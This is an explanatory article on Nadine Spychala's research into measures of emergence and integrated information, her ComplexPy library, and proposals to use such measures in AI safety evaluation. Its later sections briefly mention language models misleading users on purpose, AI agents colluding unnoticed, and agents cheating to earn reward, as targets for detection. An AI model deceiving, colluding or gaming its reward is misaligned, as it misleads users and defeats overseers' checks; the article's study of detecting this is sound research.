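# Nadine Spychala on measures of emergence and integrated information, and their use in AI safety

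## Who is Nadine Spychala, and what has Spychala built?

Nadine Spychala is a research software engineer at King's College London and a doctoral researcher at the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science, at the University of Sussex. She studies measures of emergence and complexity, which are formulas that take a record of many interacting parts changing over time and calculate a number that describes how the whole relates to those parts. Other researchers, some at Sussex, devised the measures. Spychala tests them on simulated data and has written ComplexPy, an open-source Python library for computing and comparing them.

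The work is relevant to AI because neural networks have the form that the measures require. They consist of many simple units, and people mostly care about what the units do together. In 2024 Spychala did a preliminary study of whether such measures could help evaluate the safety of AI systems. Spychala did this as a part-time fellow of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety.

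### Starlings, parts and wholes

Spychala explains emergence with a flock of starlings. The position and velocity of every bird are the micro variables, X, which describe the system's parts. A macro variable, V, such as the flock's centre, is computed from X and describes the flock as a whole. Nobody can recover the birds' positions from the centre, because three birds at 1, 2 and 6 metres along a line have the same centre, 3 metres, as three birds at 2, 3 and 4 metres.

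So an observer with a full list of the birds learns nothing more about the flock at this instant from its centre. The observer can also compare how well the present centre and each individual bird predict where the flock will be in a second. In the sense behind the measure that ComplexPy computes, a macro variable shows causal emergence when it predicts the system's future beyond what the parts predict individually. The comparison is with individual parts because all the birds taken together always predict at least as well as a centre computed from them.

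Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth, both at Sussex, apply a different criterion, dynamical independence, to the same flock. The flock's centre meets it if, once an observer knows the centre's past, information about the individual birds doesn't improve predictions of the centre's future. The flock then behaves as if it had its own laws. A macro variable could meet one criterion and fail the other, so we can say how emergent a system is only after choosing a definition and a macro variable.

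Both definitions are narrower than the usual meaning of "emergence". In *Emergence*, a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the defining feature, meaning that the whole has properties that the individual parts lack. McKenzie also discusses other characteristics associated with emergence, including unpredictability, irreducibility, self-organisation and discontinuities. A flock of starlings has a shape that no single starling has, which is enough for novelty regardless of the value a prediction-based formula gives.

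People who work on language models use "emergence" in a different sense. For them, an "emergent ability" is typically a skill, such as arithmetic in several steps, that small models lack and larger ones show, sometimes after an abrupt jump. Researchers find these abilities by comparing the test scores of models of different sizes, whereas computing one of the measures Spychala works with requires recording the parts of a single system from moment to moment. Either kind of emergence can occur without the other. A flock of starlings can score high on these measures without learning anything, and a model might gain a skill abruptly without any macro variable of its internal activity becoming better at prediction.

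Complexity differs from both. Spychala calls a system complex when its parts are segregated, each doing something of its own, and also integrated, acting as a coherent whole. Starlings that acted independently would show only segregation, and starlings in a rigid formation would show only integration. Her own example is the brain, where some areas deal mainly with language and others with movement, while all the neurons together guide behaviour. Complexity concerns how the parts relate to one another and needs no macro variable, whereas emergence always relates two levels.

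Even that is only one possible definition. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, treat complexity as many-sided, with disorder, nonlinearity and self-organisation among its features, and examine whether a selection of widely used measures captures it. Some of the classic measures date from the 1980s. Measures of emergence are recent and researchers have tested them far less, a gap that Spychala's doctoral work addresses.

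### From psychology to complex systems

Spychala mentions a background in psychology on her undated personal page, along with earlier jobs as a psychologist and as a data scientist in medical education research. Her first substantial publication came from the psychology department at the University of Oldenburg. In *Exploring Self-Paced Embodiable Neurofeedback for Post-stroke Motor Rehabilitation*, Spychala, Debener and colleagues (2020) connected a robotic hand to a brain-computer interface, a system that reads electrical activity from the scalp and turns it into commands. Nine stroke patients and nine healthy people of similar age imagined opening or closing their right hand, and the robotic hand moved whenever the software detected an imagined movement. Unlike in most training of this kind, participants chose when to try.

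Participants had modest control of the hand. Spychala and colleagues measured how often it did what the participant intended, in five-second intervals, and the average was about 58% for the patients and 54% for the healthy group. In each group, 18 of the 27 individual scores (nine people, three tasks) were above chance. The researchers concluded that the method is feasible for stroke patients, and the near-equal scores support this. The study did not test whether anyone's real hand recovered.

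Before her doctorate, Spychala also began studying information integration in variational inference, a family of methods that approximate a hard-to-compute probability distribution with the closest one from a simpler set. She says she is still working on this, but she appears not to have published anything from it yet.

Spychala's doctorate, which she describes as being in its final stage, is about validating measures, which means checking that they behave sensibly before anyone relies on them. Nobody knows how much emergence a living brain has, so a number computed from brain recordings cannot be checked against the truth. In a simulation, the researcher sets how strongly the parts influence one another and how much random noise disturbs them, and can watch how the measure responds. For example, the researcher can test whether a measure can report emergence among parts that do not influence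 one another at all. The true amount of emergence is unknown in a simulation too, so the check only works in cases where people can agree beforehand on what should happen.

The scope of this work may have narrowed. In October 2022 Spychala helped organise the University of Sussex's online symposium *Rethinking computational approaches to the mind* (2022), whose speakers included Joseph Lizier on software for tracing information in complex systems and Jessica Flack on the relation between micro and macro levels. Her biography for the symposium describes her as validating measures in both simulated and empirical data. Her later King's College London biography, *Nadine Spychala*, mentions validating them only in canonical models, the standard simulated systems of the field, and says the results should inform empirical research.

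As of December 2026, Spychala appears to have no public thesis, and no paper that reports how the measures of emergence performed in these simulations. The only recorded talk on emergence that she links to is about the AI safety project.

The closest work is *Granger Causality Maps for Langevin Systems* (Barnett, Wahl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a related subject, the flow of information between the parts of a system. Spychala is third of its four authors. In *Publications*, the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science lists the paper under 2026, in the journal *Physical Review E*. One variable "Granger-causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the rest of the record already allows. A Langevin system is one whose state changes according to fixed rules and random noise. Benjamin Wahl and others had earlier proposed mapping the flow by calculating it separately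 at each possible state, treating the rules as linear near that state. Their method left holes in the maps because it failed wherever small disturbances grow instead of dying away.

Barnett and colleagues derive a formula that works directly from the local equations and, under fairly general conditions, fills the holes. With a single source variable, it reduces to solving a quadratic equation. They test it on the Lorenz system, three equations known for chaotic behaviour, which gives six directed pairs of variables. Five pairs show some flow. The flow from the third variable to the first is zero everywhere, as it should be, because the third variable does not appear in the first one's equation.

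None of this involves a macro variable, so it is not a measure of emergence. The authors propose using their maps to study emergence in flocking models, and they suggest that analysing the flow between layers of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, may help with AI safety. They test neither idea. They also acknowledge that time delays are an obstacle, because signals in neural systems generally take time to travel and standard Langevin equations do not account for this.

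Spychala also has a second career in research software. The Software Sustainability Institute, which promotes better software in research, made her a fellow for 2023/2024. In her fellow profile on the institute's site, *Nadine Spychala*, she writes that obstacles with software had badly hurt her productivity as a researcher. She used the fellowship to train research communities she already belonged to. One result was Spychala (2023), *Collaborative Research Software Engineering in Python*, a 90-minute tutorial at the Artificial Life conference in Sapporo. At King's, she belongs to a new central team of research software engineers.

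### ComplexPy

Spychala developed the library out of the same frustration. Anyone who wanted to compare measures of emergence and complexity had to collect code from separate repositories, in different programming languages, and some of it was for MATLAB, a commercial program that needs a paid licence. She had mentoring from Open Life Science, a programme for open research projects. In her March 2022 report for the programme, she explained that getting the measures to run side by side would take a lot of work, and that a shared library would spare others from repeating it.

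The main function, `compute_emergence`, takes functions that generate or load data, functions that compute measures, and the settings for each, and runs all the combinations in a single call. For a simulated network with ten connection strengths and ten noise levels, and a measure with two settings, that makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 calculations. The output includes the settings alongside the results, so the user can go straight to the cases of interest. This is the right design for validation, because a measure that looks sensible at one noise level may not at another.

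Whole-parts emergence is the information that a macro variable carries about its own future, minus the information that each part alone carries about that future. ComplexPy has two versions of this measure. `shannon_wpe` uses ordinary mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its weakness is double counting. If ten starlings all carry the same information, the subtraction removes it ten times. `phiid_wpe` uses Integrated Information Decomposition, which splits information into redundant pieces (which several parts each carry), unique pieces and synergistic pieces (which parts carry only together). This gives a way to deal with the double counting, but the user has to choose among several definitions of redundancy.

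In March 2022 the library had one working measure, written in MATLAB. Spychala had spent about three months getting it to run from Python through a package called oct2py, which eventually took what she called "a few hacky interventions". Her mentor and the code's reviewers pressed her to rewrite the MATLAB parts in Python. She agreed, and planned to do so within the following year, as well as add another measure, produce teaching material and publish a first release.

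More than four years later, some of this exists. ComplexPy now has installation and beginners' guides and an explanation of the theory. It still needs MATLAB R2023b or later, though removing that dependency remains a goal. In one respect the library may have become less accessible, because oct2py runs MATLAB code in GNU Octave, which is free, while the present version calls MATLAB itself. ComplexPy's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the code, but it does not cover MATLAB, which is commercial software.

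Spychala plans to add dynamical independence, measures of complexity, and G-emergence, an older measure that builds on Granger causality. ComplexPy is meant for comparing many measures, but it currently documents only one, in two versions, so it cannot yet compare whole-parts emergence with dynamical independence, its main rival from Sussex. Spychala also plans more simulated systems, ready-made loaders for real data and a full set of automated tests. Someone with recordings from a neural network could use ComplexPy today, but would have to write the loading function.

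Nothing in the repository points to a change in 2026. The newest MATLAB version it lists is R2025b, and the suggested citation is dated 2025. ComplexPy has no tagged release (a fixed, numbered version), so Spychala asks people who cite it to name the exact commit (the snapshot of the code) they ran, or at least the date they downloaded it.

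## How do the measures of emergence and integration work?

The measure in ComplexPy comes from Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and their co-authors. The alternatives are Barnett and Seth's dynamical independence and a theory by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel that is also called causal emergence. All three use mutual information in some form, but they can give conflicting results for very simple systems.

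### Redundancy and synergy

Mutual information, written I(A; B), is 1 bit if B is a fair coin flip and A is an exact copy of it, and 0 if the two are unrelated. When A comes from the present and B from the future, it measures how well A predicts B.

When there are several sources, mutual information doesn't distinguish synergistic from redundant information. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two letters. If one letter holds an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither conveys anything alone, so the information is synergistic. If both letters hold the same plain message, the information is redundant. The mutual information between the pair of letters and the message is the same in both cases, because the pair conveys the whole message either way.

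Williams and Beer proposed a way to separate the two cases in 2010, called partial information decomposition. For two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

The information from X₁ alone is the redundancy plus what is unique to X₁, and likewise for X₂. There are three measurable quantities but four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy before they can calculate the other three.

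### Psi, Delta and Gamma

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, get round this gap with three quantities that need only ordinary mutual information. V is the macro variable, X₁, X₂ and so on are the parts, and a prime marks the same variable at a later moment:

- Psi = I(V; V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; V′)
- Delta = maxⱼ [ I(V; Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ′) ]
- Gamma = maxⱼ I(V; Xⱼ′)

Psi is the whole-parts emergence that ComplexPy calculates. Delta is a similar comparison for predictions of a single part, using the part that gives the highest result. Gamma is the most that V predicts about any one part.

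A positive Psi is enough to establish causal emergence. A positive Delta establishes downward causation, meaning that V predicts something about an individual part that no part predicts on its own. A positive Psi with a Gamma of zero establishes causal decoupling, where V predicts its own future but not the future of any individual part. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a Psi of zero or below doesn't rule out emergence.

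Three toy systems illustrate the tests. Each part of a system is a bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

(a) There are two bits. The first becomes the XOR of both, and the second is random at every step. V is their XOR.

(b) There are two bits, random at every step except that their XOR, or parity, never changes. V is the parity.

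(c) There are three copies of one bit, which never changes. V is that bit.

| System | Psi | Delta | Gamma | What the values establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Downward causation |
| (b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Causal decoupling |
| (c) | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 | Nothing |

In (a), neither bit alone helps predict the first bit's next value, but their XOR determines it, so Delta is 1. The next value of V includes a new random bit, so nothing predicts it and Psi is 0. Downward causation is one form of causal emergence in this theory, so (a) is emergent, but Psi alone would not detect this.

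In (b), the current parity perfectly predicts the next one, while neither bit alone predicts anything. Rosas and colleagues compare such a variable to "a sort of statistical ghost". If the parity persisted only nine times in ten, Psi would fall to about 0.53.

In (c), any single bit reveals V, and Rosas and colleagues prove that no such variable can be causally emergent. But Psi is −2 because it subtracts the same bit three times, and this can also hide real emergence. Suppose (b) and (c) are combined into one system of five bits, and V consists of both the copied bit and the parity. V then predicts 2 bits of its own future, and the three copies predict 1 bit each, so Psi is 2 − 3 = −1, even though the parity is as emergent as it was in (b).

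### Double counting

Integrated Information Decomposition (PhiID) removes the double counting by putting each piece of information in only one category. In *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) classify information by how the parts carry it now and how they will carry it later. Two parts can carry information in four ways at each moment (redundantly, synergistically, or uniquely in either part), which gives 4 × 4 = 16 categories. In (a), one bit goes from synergistic to unique. In (b), it stays synergistic. When both parts hold a copy of a persisting bit, the bit is redundant at both moments and is counted once. A system can have causally emergent variables only if some of its information starts out synergistic, so the system with copies has none.

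The number of pieces grows very quickly as parts are added, so this is impractical for large systems. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise that starts from Psi and adds back the redundancy in steps. With n parts, the first step adds (n − 1) times the information that all n parts share about V's future. For (c) that gives −2 + 2 × 1 = 0, which is the correct value. The first step doesn't change Psi for the five-bit system, because the parity bits share no information with the copies. Only the third step, which covers groups of three, adds the missing 2 bits and brings Psi to 1.

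Sas and colleagues tested these corrections on a simulated flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre as V. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled in a rigid formation and Psi averaged −1.39. The first correction raised it to 0.66. In a looser flock, the same correction raised Psi from 0.63 to 0.78. With every correction applied, the rigid flock scored as more emergent than the looser one, reversing the original ranking. Validation requires cases where people agree on the answer in advance, and flocks had seemed to be one. In recordings of ten real fish, the first correction raised Psi from about zero to 0.98.

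Unlike the original Psi, these corrected values depend on how redundancy is defined. Sas and colleagues use minimum mutual information, which takes the smallest amount of information that any part carries as the amount they all share, whether or not the content is the same. For two unrelated bits that each persist, with V as the pair, Psi is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The minimum is 1, so the corrected value is 1, and the unrelated bits look emergent. Sas and colleagues reply that this definition is easy to compute and behaves much like several others in Gaussian systems (those whose variables follow bell curves), and that different definitions tend to give qualitatively similar results in practice. Repeating the fish analysis with a definition that assigns no redundancy to independent parts would show how much of the 0.98 depends on the choice of definition.

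Researchers have not agreed on an alternative. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and check them against 20 properties that researchers have wanted redundancy to have. The best proposal has 16. Some of the properties contradict one another, so no definition can have them all. For example, with three or more sources, a definition must give up something more basic if it keeps every piece of information non-negative, assigns no redundancy to independent sources and ignores how the states are labelled. A positive uncorrected Psi is the safer evidence because it holds under any definition that meets a few basic conditions.

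### Integrated information

Psi needs a macro variable, whereas integrated information compares the whole system with its parts directly. The "whole-minus-sum" version for two parts is:

Phi = I(X; X′) − I(X₁; X₁′) − I(X₂; X₂′)

X stands for both parts together. For larger systems, researchers try every way of cutting the system in two and keep the cut that loses the least information, after adjusting for uneven cuts.

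Two copies of a persisting bit give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Some researchers rejected the measure because it is hard to say what negative integration would mean. According to PhiID, the result is negative because the formula twice subtracts information that is redundant at both moments, though it occurs only once. The corrected version adds it back, which gives −1 + 1 = 0. This correction can reverse a finding. In a simulation of whole-brain activity, Mediano and colleagues found that the original measure dropped, often below zero, just where the brain regions' firing rose sharply, while the corrected measure peaked there.

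Even a sensible total can be the same for systems that work differently. Systems (a) and (b) both have a Phi of 1, and so does a system in which one part simply passes its bit to the other. That last system has no synergy and so no emergence.

The corrected version has some support as a measure of complexity. In *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022) simulated eight groups of 32 oscillators. The measure was zero when the oscillators ran out of step, low when they were locked together, and peaked sharply in between. This fits Spychala's description of complexity as segregation combined with integration. But random errors in 5% of the recorded bits could reduce the measure by 70%.

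The name comes from integrated information theory, which claims that a quantity called Phi gives the amount of consciousness in any physical system. The 2022 work sets that claim aside. The theory's current Phi also differs from the formula above and is much more complicated. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Integrated information theory* that it is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. Researchers have computed only proxies, which Barrett and colleagues distinguish from approximations. The group, which includes Mediano, Rosas, Barnett and Seth, is not hostile to the theory and credits it with inspiring a useful test of consciousness in brain-injured patients. A high whole-minus-sum Phi in a simulation or a neural network is evidence about how its parts share information, but not evidence that it is conscious.

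### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, avoid redundancy altogether. They measure what the micro variables add to V's own past with a quantity called transfer entropy:

T(X → V) = H(V′ | past of V) − H(V′ | past of V and X)

H(A | B) is the uncertainty remaining about A once B is known. V is dynamically independent when T is zero, and the larger T is, the further V is from independence. Their example is a galaxy, where the total momentum and average position of the stars perfectly predict their own future values. Most macro variables one could invent would not be dynamically independent.

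V is dynamically independent in all three toy systems, even though Psi is 0, 1 and −2. In (b) and (c), V already predicts itself perfectly. In (a), nothing predicts V, so the individual bits cannot improve on its own past. Barnett and Seth accept that a dynamically independent variable may predict itself poorly or not at all. This is a drawback, because pure noise qualifies. The first bit of (a) is not dynamically independent. Given only its own past, its next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but both bits together determine it, so T is 1.

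T has the advantage of staying the same however one divides the system into parts, whereas Psi can change. For example, the state of system (b) could equally be described by its parity and its first bit. If those are the parts, one of them is V itself, and Psi drops from 1 to 0. In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) defend this by arguing that a theory about parts and wholes should give different answers for different parts. That is reasonable, but it makes a value of Psi uninformative unless the researcher has a good reason for choosing those parts.

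The two approaches also disagree about downward causation. Barnett and Seth hold that it cannot occur, because V adds nothing once an observer knows all the micro variables. The downward causation in (a) exists only relative to each bit taken alone.

### Hoel's causal emergence and the meaning of "causal"

All the measures so far can be calculated by watching a system. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, objects that this is not enough for causation, because mutual information depends on which states happened to occur in the data. His theory starts from what the system would do if someone set it to each possible state in turn, usually giving every state equal weight. He then scores each level of description:

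CP = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single possible successor and 0 when the next state is random. Specificity is 1 when the effects spread evenly over all the states, and it falls when many states lead to the same few. Causal emergence is the gain in CP from grouping states. In (b), CP is 0.5 for the four states of the two bits and 1 for the parity, so the parity is emergent under both theories.

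System (c) shows how CP and Psi differ. The three copies always agree, so a record contains only 000 and 111. If each bit keeps its value, each of the eight possible states leads to itself, so CP is already 1 and grouping cannot improve it. If the three bits instead take a majority vote at each step, all eight states lead to 000 or 111, CP is 1/3, and grouping the states by majority raises it to 1. The record is identical in both cases, and Psi is −2 in both. Only an intervention that made one copy disagree with the others would distinguish the two cases.

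Mediano and colleagues reply in their review that their formulas work with either kind of data. If the probabilities come from interventions, and some technical conditions hold, the results are causal in Hoel's sense. If they come from observation, the results are about prediction. They add that the causal and predictive results coincide when all the relevant variables are recorded. The copied bits are an exception, since every bit is recorded but the mechanism is still unknown. "Causal emergence" calculated from passive recordings is best read as a statement about prediction.

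An earlier version of Hoel's theory weighted all of a system's states equally. Barnett and Seth point out that many continuous systems have no uniform distribution over their states, and that the real system may never visit most of the states given equal weight. Hoel answers that the new version can also find emergence with the observed distribution. The theory also needs the probability of every transition between states. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend it from one chosen sequence of groupings of states to all possible groupings, of which there are 4,140 for just eight states. They assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly.

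### Averages and short records

Every value above is an average over time. Varley (2022), in *Flickering Emergences*, shows that a system can be emergent on average while its emergence breaks down at particular moments, as when a predator scatters a flock. In (b), where the parity persists nine times in ten, the old parity gives about 0.85 bits of information about the new one when it persists, and about −2.3 bits when it flips, because the old parity was then misleading. The average of 0.53 bits doesn't show this variation. The problem affects both Hoel's approach and PhiID, and Varley expects it in any measure that uses mutual information over time, though he does not think it disqualifies them. The moment-by-moment values can be calculated, and for some purposes the breakdowns may be what matters.

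Short records cause a different problem. Unrelated variables match by chance, so estimates of mutual information tend to be too high. Psi subtracts one such estimate for every part, so the errors cancel only partly, and whether Psi ends up too high or too low depends on the number of parts and on how many values V can take. Gamma is a maximum of estimates, so it will almost never be exactly zero, even when the true value is. When Rosas and colleagues tested moving patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, Gamma was 0.009, while the patterns' information about their own future was 0.99. They concluded only that the patterns may be causally decoupled.

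The usual remedy is a surrogate test. The researcher shuffles the time steps, which destroys the link between present and future, and recalculates Psi on many shuffled records. The average of these values estimates the bias, which the researcher subtracts, and their spread shows how large Psi could be by chance alone. Shuffling also removes each part's dependence on its own past, so for slowly changing signals the test can make a result look more certain than it is. The test doesn't correct for double counting, which remains however long the record is.

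## What did Spychala propose for AI safety, and has it been shown to work?

In a 2024 project, Spychala asked whether measures of emergence could help people evaluate AI systems for safety, but nobody appears to have shown that they can. Other researchers have since calculated such measures inside language models, during training, and in groups of AI agents. In several cases, they predicted or changed how well a system performed. Hardly any of the results involve behaviour that a safety evaluation would look for, such as deception or hidden coordination.

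### The fellowship and the talk

Spychala was a part-time PIBBSS fellow from June to September 2024. On 12 September she gave a talk, "Exploring the potential of formal approaches to emergence for AI safety", at PIBBSS's online symposium. In a later review of the programme, PIBBSS described her project as a "preliminary investigation" of using these measures in safety evaluation.

The review links to a recording of the talk. It also links to a paper or post for four of the twelve fellows, but not for Spychala. It counts emergence measures among the programme's theoretical work. There appears to be no public written record of which measures or AI systems she considered, which dangers she had in mind, or whether she ran any calculations. The measures themselves and other people's later work suggest what such an evaluation would need, but this may not match her argument.

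### What a safety evaluation would need

Suppose an evaluator measures emergence in a language model's internal activity to test whether the model sometimes misleads its users on purpose. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a part, which could be a single neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier in the text). Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the theory does not settle this choice, and they recommend repeating the analysis with different parts.

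An attention head also produces a long list of numbers at every step, but many of the methods need a single number. One shortcut is to use the overall size of the output, which measures how strongly the head acts but not what it contributes. If a head pushed the model towards refusing a request at one step and equally hard towards complying at the next, this number would stay the same.

The measures compare a system's state at one time with its state at a later time. A flock has only one time axis, but a network has several possible ones: successive tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes), successive layers, training steps, or rounds of play between agents. Across layers, the parts don't persist, because an attention head in layer 5 has no counterpart in layer 6. They do persist across tokens, but a head in a late layer can affect one in an early layer at the next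 token only through the token the model has just chosen. Much of what the heads have in common may also come from processing the same text.

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that models that reason in writing before they answer need less synergy in any one step, because they move intermediate results into the text. If that is right, a more capable model could score lower.

Choosing the macro variable is harder still. The centre is an obvious choice for a flock, but nobody knows which summary of a model's activity would correspond to an intention to mislead. One option is to train another network to find the variable. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) describes the Neural Information Squeezer, which searches for variables that are emergent in Hoel's sense. Its successor, NIS+, directly maximises effective information, the central quantity in Hoel's earlier theory. Riedl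 and Rosas cite work from 2024 that does something similar with Psi. Such a search finds whichever variable scores highest, which may have nothing to do with safety. It can also fit chance patterns in the data, so the evaluator has to check the score on data that the search did not use.

The evaluator then has to estimate the measure. Separating all the redundant, unique and synergistic information about a single target takes 18 terms for three parts, 7,579 for five and about 7.8 million for six. Psi avoids this, but its estimates are badly biased in large networks. Suppose a model has 300 heads, and the evaluator records 100 tokens and sorts every signal into four levels. The estimated mutual information between two unrelated signals would average about 0.065 bits, although the true value is zero. Psi subtracts one such estimate for every head, about 19 bits in total, while a four-level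 macro variable can predict at most 2 bits of its own future. Real redundancy lowers Psi further, by another 3 bits if each head truly carries just 0.01 bits about the macro variable's future. The evaluator can estimate the bias from shuffled records and remove most of it, but the result is then a small difference between large, uncertain numbers.

The evaluator also needs a baseline, such as the same network before training, because a high value means little if an untrained network has it too. Researchers would also have to show that the value correlates with misleading answers. For this, they would need models they know give misleading answers and similar models they know give honest ones. The measure would have to distinguish the two on new cases better than simpler statistics do.

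Riedl and Rosas describe a ladder of evidence for claims about synergy: detecting it, locating it, showing by intervention that it has effects, controlling it, and making predictions from it. The order is sensible, but the steps apply equally to any kind of behaviour, so a researcher could complete them all without learning anything about safety.

### Synergy inside language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt on language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They gave models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. In most of the models, they recorded the size of each attention head's output over 100 generated tokens. In DeepSeek, they recorded experts, which are modules the model switches between, instead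 of attention heads.

They then applied PhiID to every pair of heads and ranked each head by how far synergy outweighed redundancy in its pairs. Three hundred heads form 44,850 pairs, which is manageable, but this method misses any synergy that needs three or more heads at once.

In all the models, the middle layers were mainly synergistic and the early and late layers mainly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also examined published snapshots of Pythia-1B from different stages of its training. The pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

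When they switched off the most synergistic heads first, the model's next-token predictions changed more than when they switched off heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, more than adding it to random heads did. Adding noise to the redundant heads lowered scores the least.

In a final experiment, they retrained half of the attention heads in a small language model for mathematics, with five runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave higher MATH scores than training a random half, by about 1.4 times the typical spread between runs, and higher scores than training the redundant half, by about 5 times that spread. Under supervised training on worked solutions, the scores did not differ significantly.

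The ranking identifies heads that matter for performance, but it is less clear that they matter because of synergy. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads used for comparison came from anywhere in the model. Choosing random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter test.

The definition of redundancy is another reason for doubt. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study used minimum mutual information. This definition can make unrelated bits look emergent, and it could distort the ranking in the same way. If two heads are independent and each is represented by a bit that never changes, solving for all 16 categories of PhiID gives 2 bits of synergy that stays synergistic and no redundancy that stays redundant. The ranking is based on these two categories, so heads with slow, independent activity could rank as highly synergistic without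 combining any information.

The interventions changed the models' behaviour, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues scored only mathematical ability. They did not test whether synergistic heads have a special role in deception or in refusing harmful requests. They suggest calculating synergy token by token, which would let an evaluator compare honest and misleading answers from the same model.

*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) addresses a reliability problem in models that take both images and text, which sometimes hallucinate, for example by describing objects that are not in the image. The method estimates how much visual and language information each attention head carries, using hypothetical cases with only one kind of input, and then corrects heads whose balance drifts. This bears more directly on safety than mathematics scores do, but it's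 weak support for measures of emergence because the method is inspired by partial information decomposition without calculating one. Its "redundant" heads are those with hardly any information, and its "synergy heads" are those left over after the sorting.

### Measures taken during training

Emergence might also be a sign of how training is going. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that causal emergence in the internal representations of reinforcement learning agents predicted their final reward better than entropy, mutual information and several other standard statistics. The paper leaves open whether emergence causes better learning or only accompanies it. The "alignment" in the title is between changes in the representation and the reward, not between an AI system and human values. The difference matters for safety because an agent that has found a way to cheat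 also earns a high reward.

*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tracks Psi at every epoch (one pass through the training data). The parts are the neurons of a reservoir (a recurrent network whose connections usually stay fixed), and the macro variable is a summary that another network learns from them. Since Psi can be negative in large systems, the paper divides it by its absolute value at the first epoch and treats a rise as more emergence. But a rise in a negative Psi doesn't necessarily mean more emergence, because it may only mean that the neurons have become less redundant. For example, removing one of three copied bits raises Psi from −2 to −1, but the system isn't emergent before or after the change.

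Riedl and Rosas offer a conjecture that might be more useful to an evaluator worried about sudden new abilities. It concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly learns to handle new ones. They expect the network's internal information to be mainly redundant during memorisation and mainly synergistic once the network generalises, and they cite 2024 experiments by Clauw and colleagues as partial support.

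Their proposed test tracks O-information, a number that is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when the reverse is true. They would count the conjecture as confirmed if the sign flips during the jump in accuracy on new examples. Such a flip could help explain the jump, but it would have to come before accuracy rises to serve as a warning.

### Groups of AI agents

Groups of agents suit the measures better than single networks because the parts are obvious and few, and rounds of play provide a time axis. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten language-model agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk to one another and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl randomly assigned each group to receive plain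 instructions, a separate persona for each agent, or an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

With the group's error as the macro variable, Psi was significantly above zero, and so was the synergy between pairs of agents. Riedl also measured how well groups of three agents predicted the future, a sign of stable collective behaviour. This was indistinguishable from zero with plain instructions or personas, but much higher when agents had to think about the others. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so they must have caused the difference. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success in the game, but groups with both tended to do better.

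A positive Psi on its own does not show that agents coordinate, because ten agents that never interact can produce one. Suppose each agent's guess has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous guess, the guesses follow bell curves with equal spread, and the macro variable is their total. The total then carries 1.20 bits about its own next value, and each agent carries 0.061 bits about the total's next value. Psi is the total's 1.20 bits minus the ten agents' combined 0.61 bits, which is 0.59 bits. The total is causally emergent by definition, and rightly so, because no single agent reveals it, but the agents are not coordinating.

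The shuffling test would not expose this, because it removes the agents' persistence too. A better baseline is an artificial group of agents that played in separate games. Validating measures on simulated systems, the subject of Spychala's doctorate, is a good way to find cases like this. Riedl did compare the results with baselines that had no coordination and with one that allowed for persistence over time, and concluded that neither kind explained them. Those comparisons are better evidence of coordination than the positive Psi is.

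Coordination between AI agents matters for safety because agents might collude in a way that nobody would notice by watching each one separately. But Riedl's agents had a harmless shared goal, and the outcome measured was their success at a game. A safety test would need both groups that researchers know are colluding and groups they know are not.

### What would count as emergence in a language model?

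Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a different standard. They think a language model shows emergence only if it succeeds at a task and has formed a new, simpler internal description that accounts for the success. The description would consist of a few coarse variables that predict what the system does and "screen off" the details, meaning the individual weights and activations are no longer needed.

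The proposal lists five conditions, at least some of which should hold: the system reorganises as it grows, it changes abruptly, it compresses information, it develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and it can use what it learned on one task to solve others. A sudden jump in test scores is not enough.

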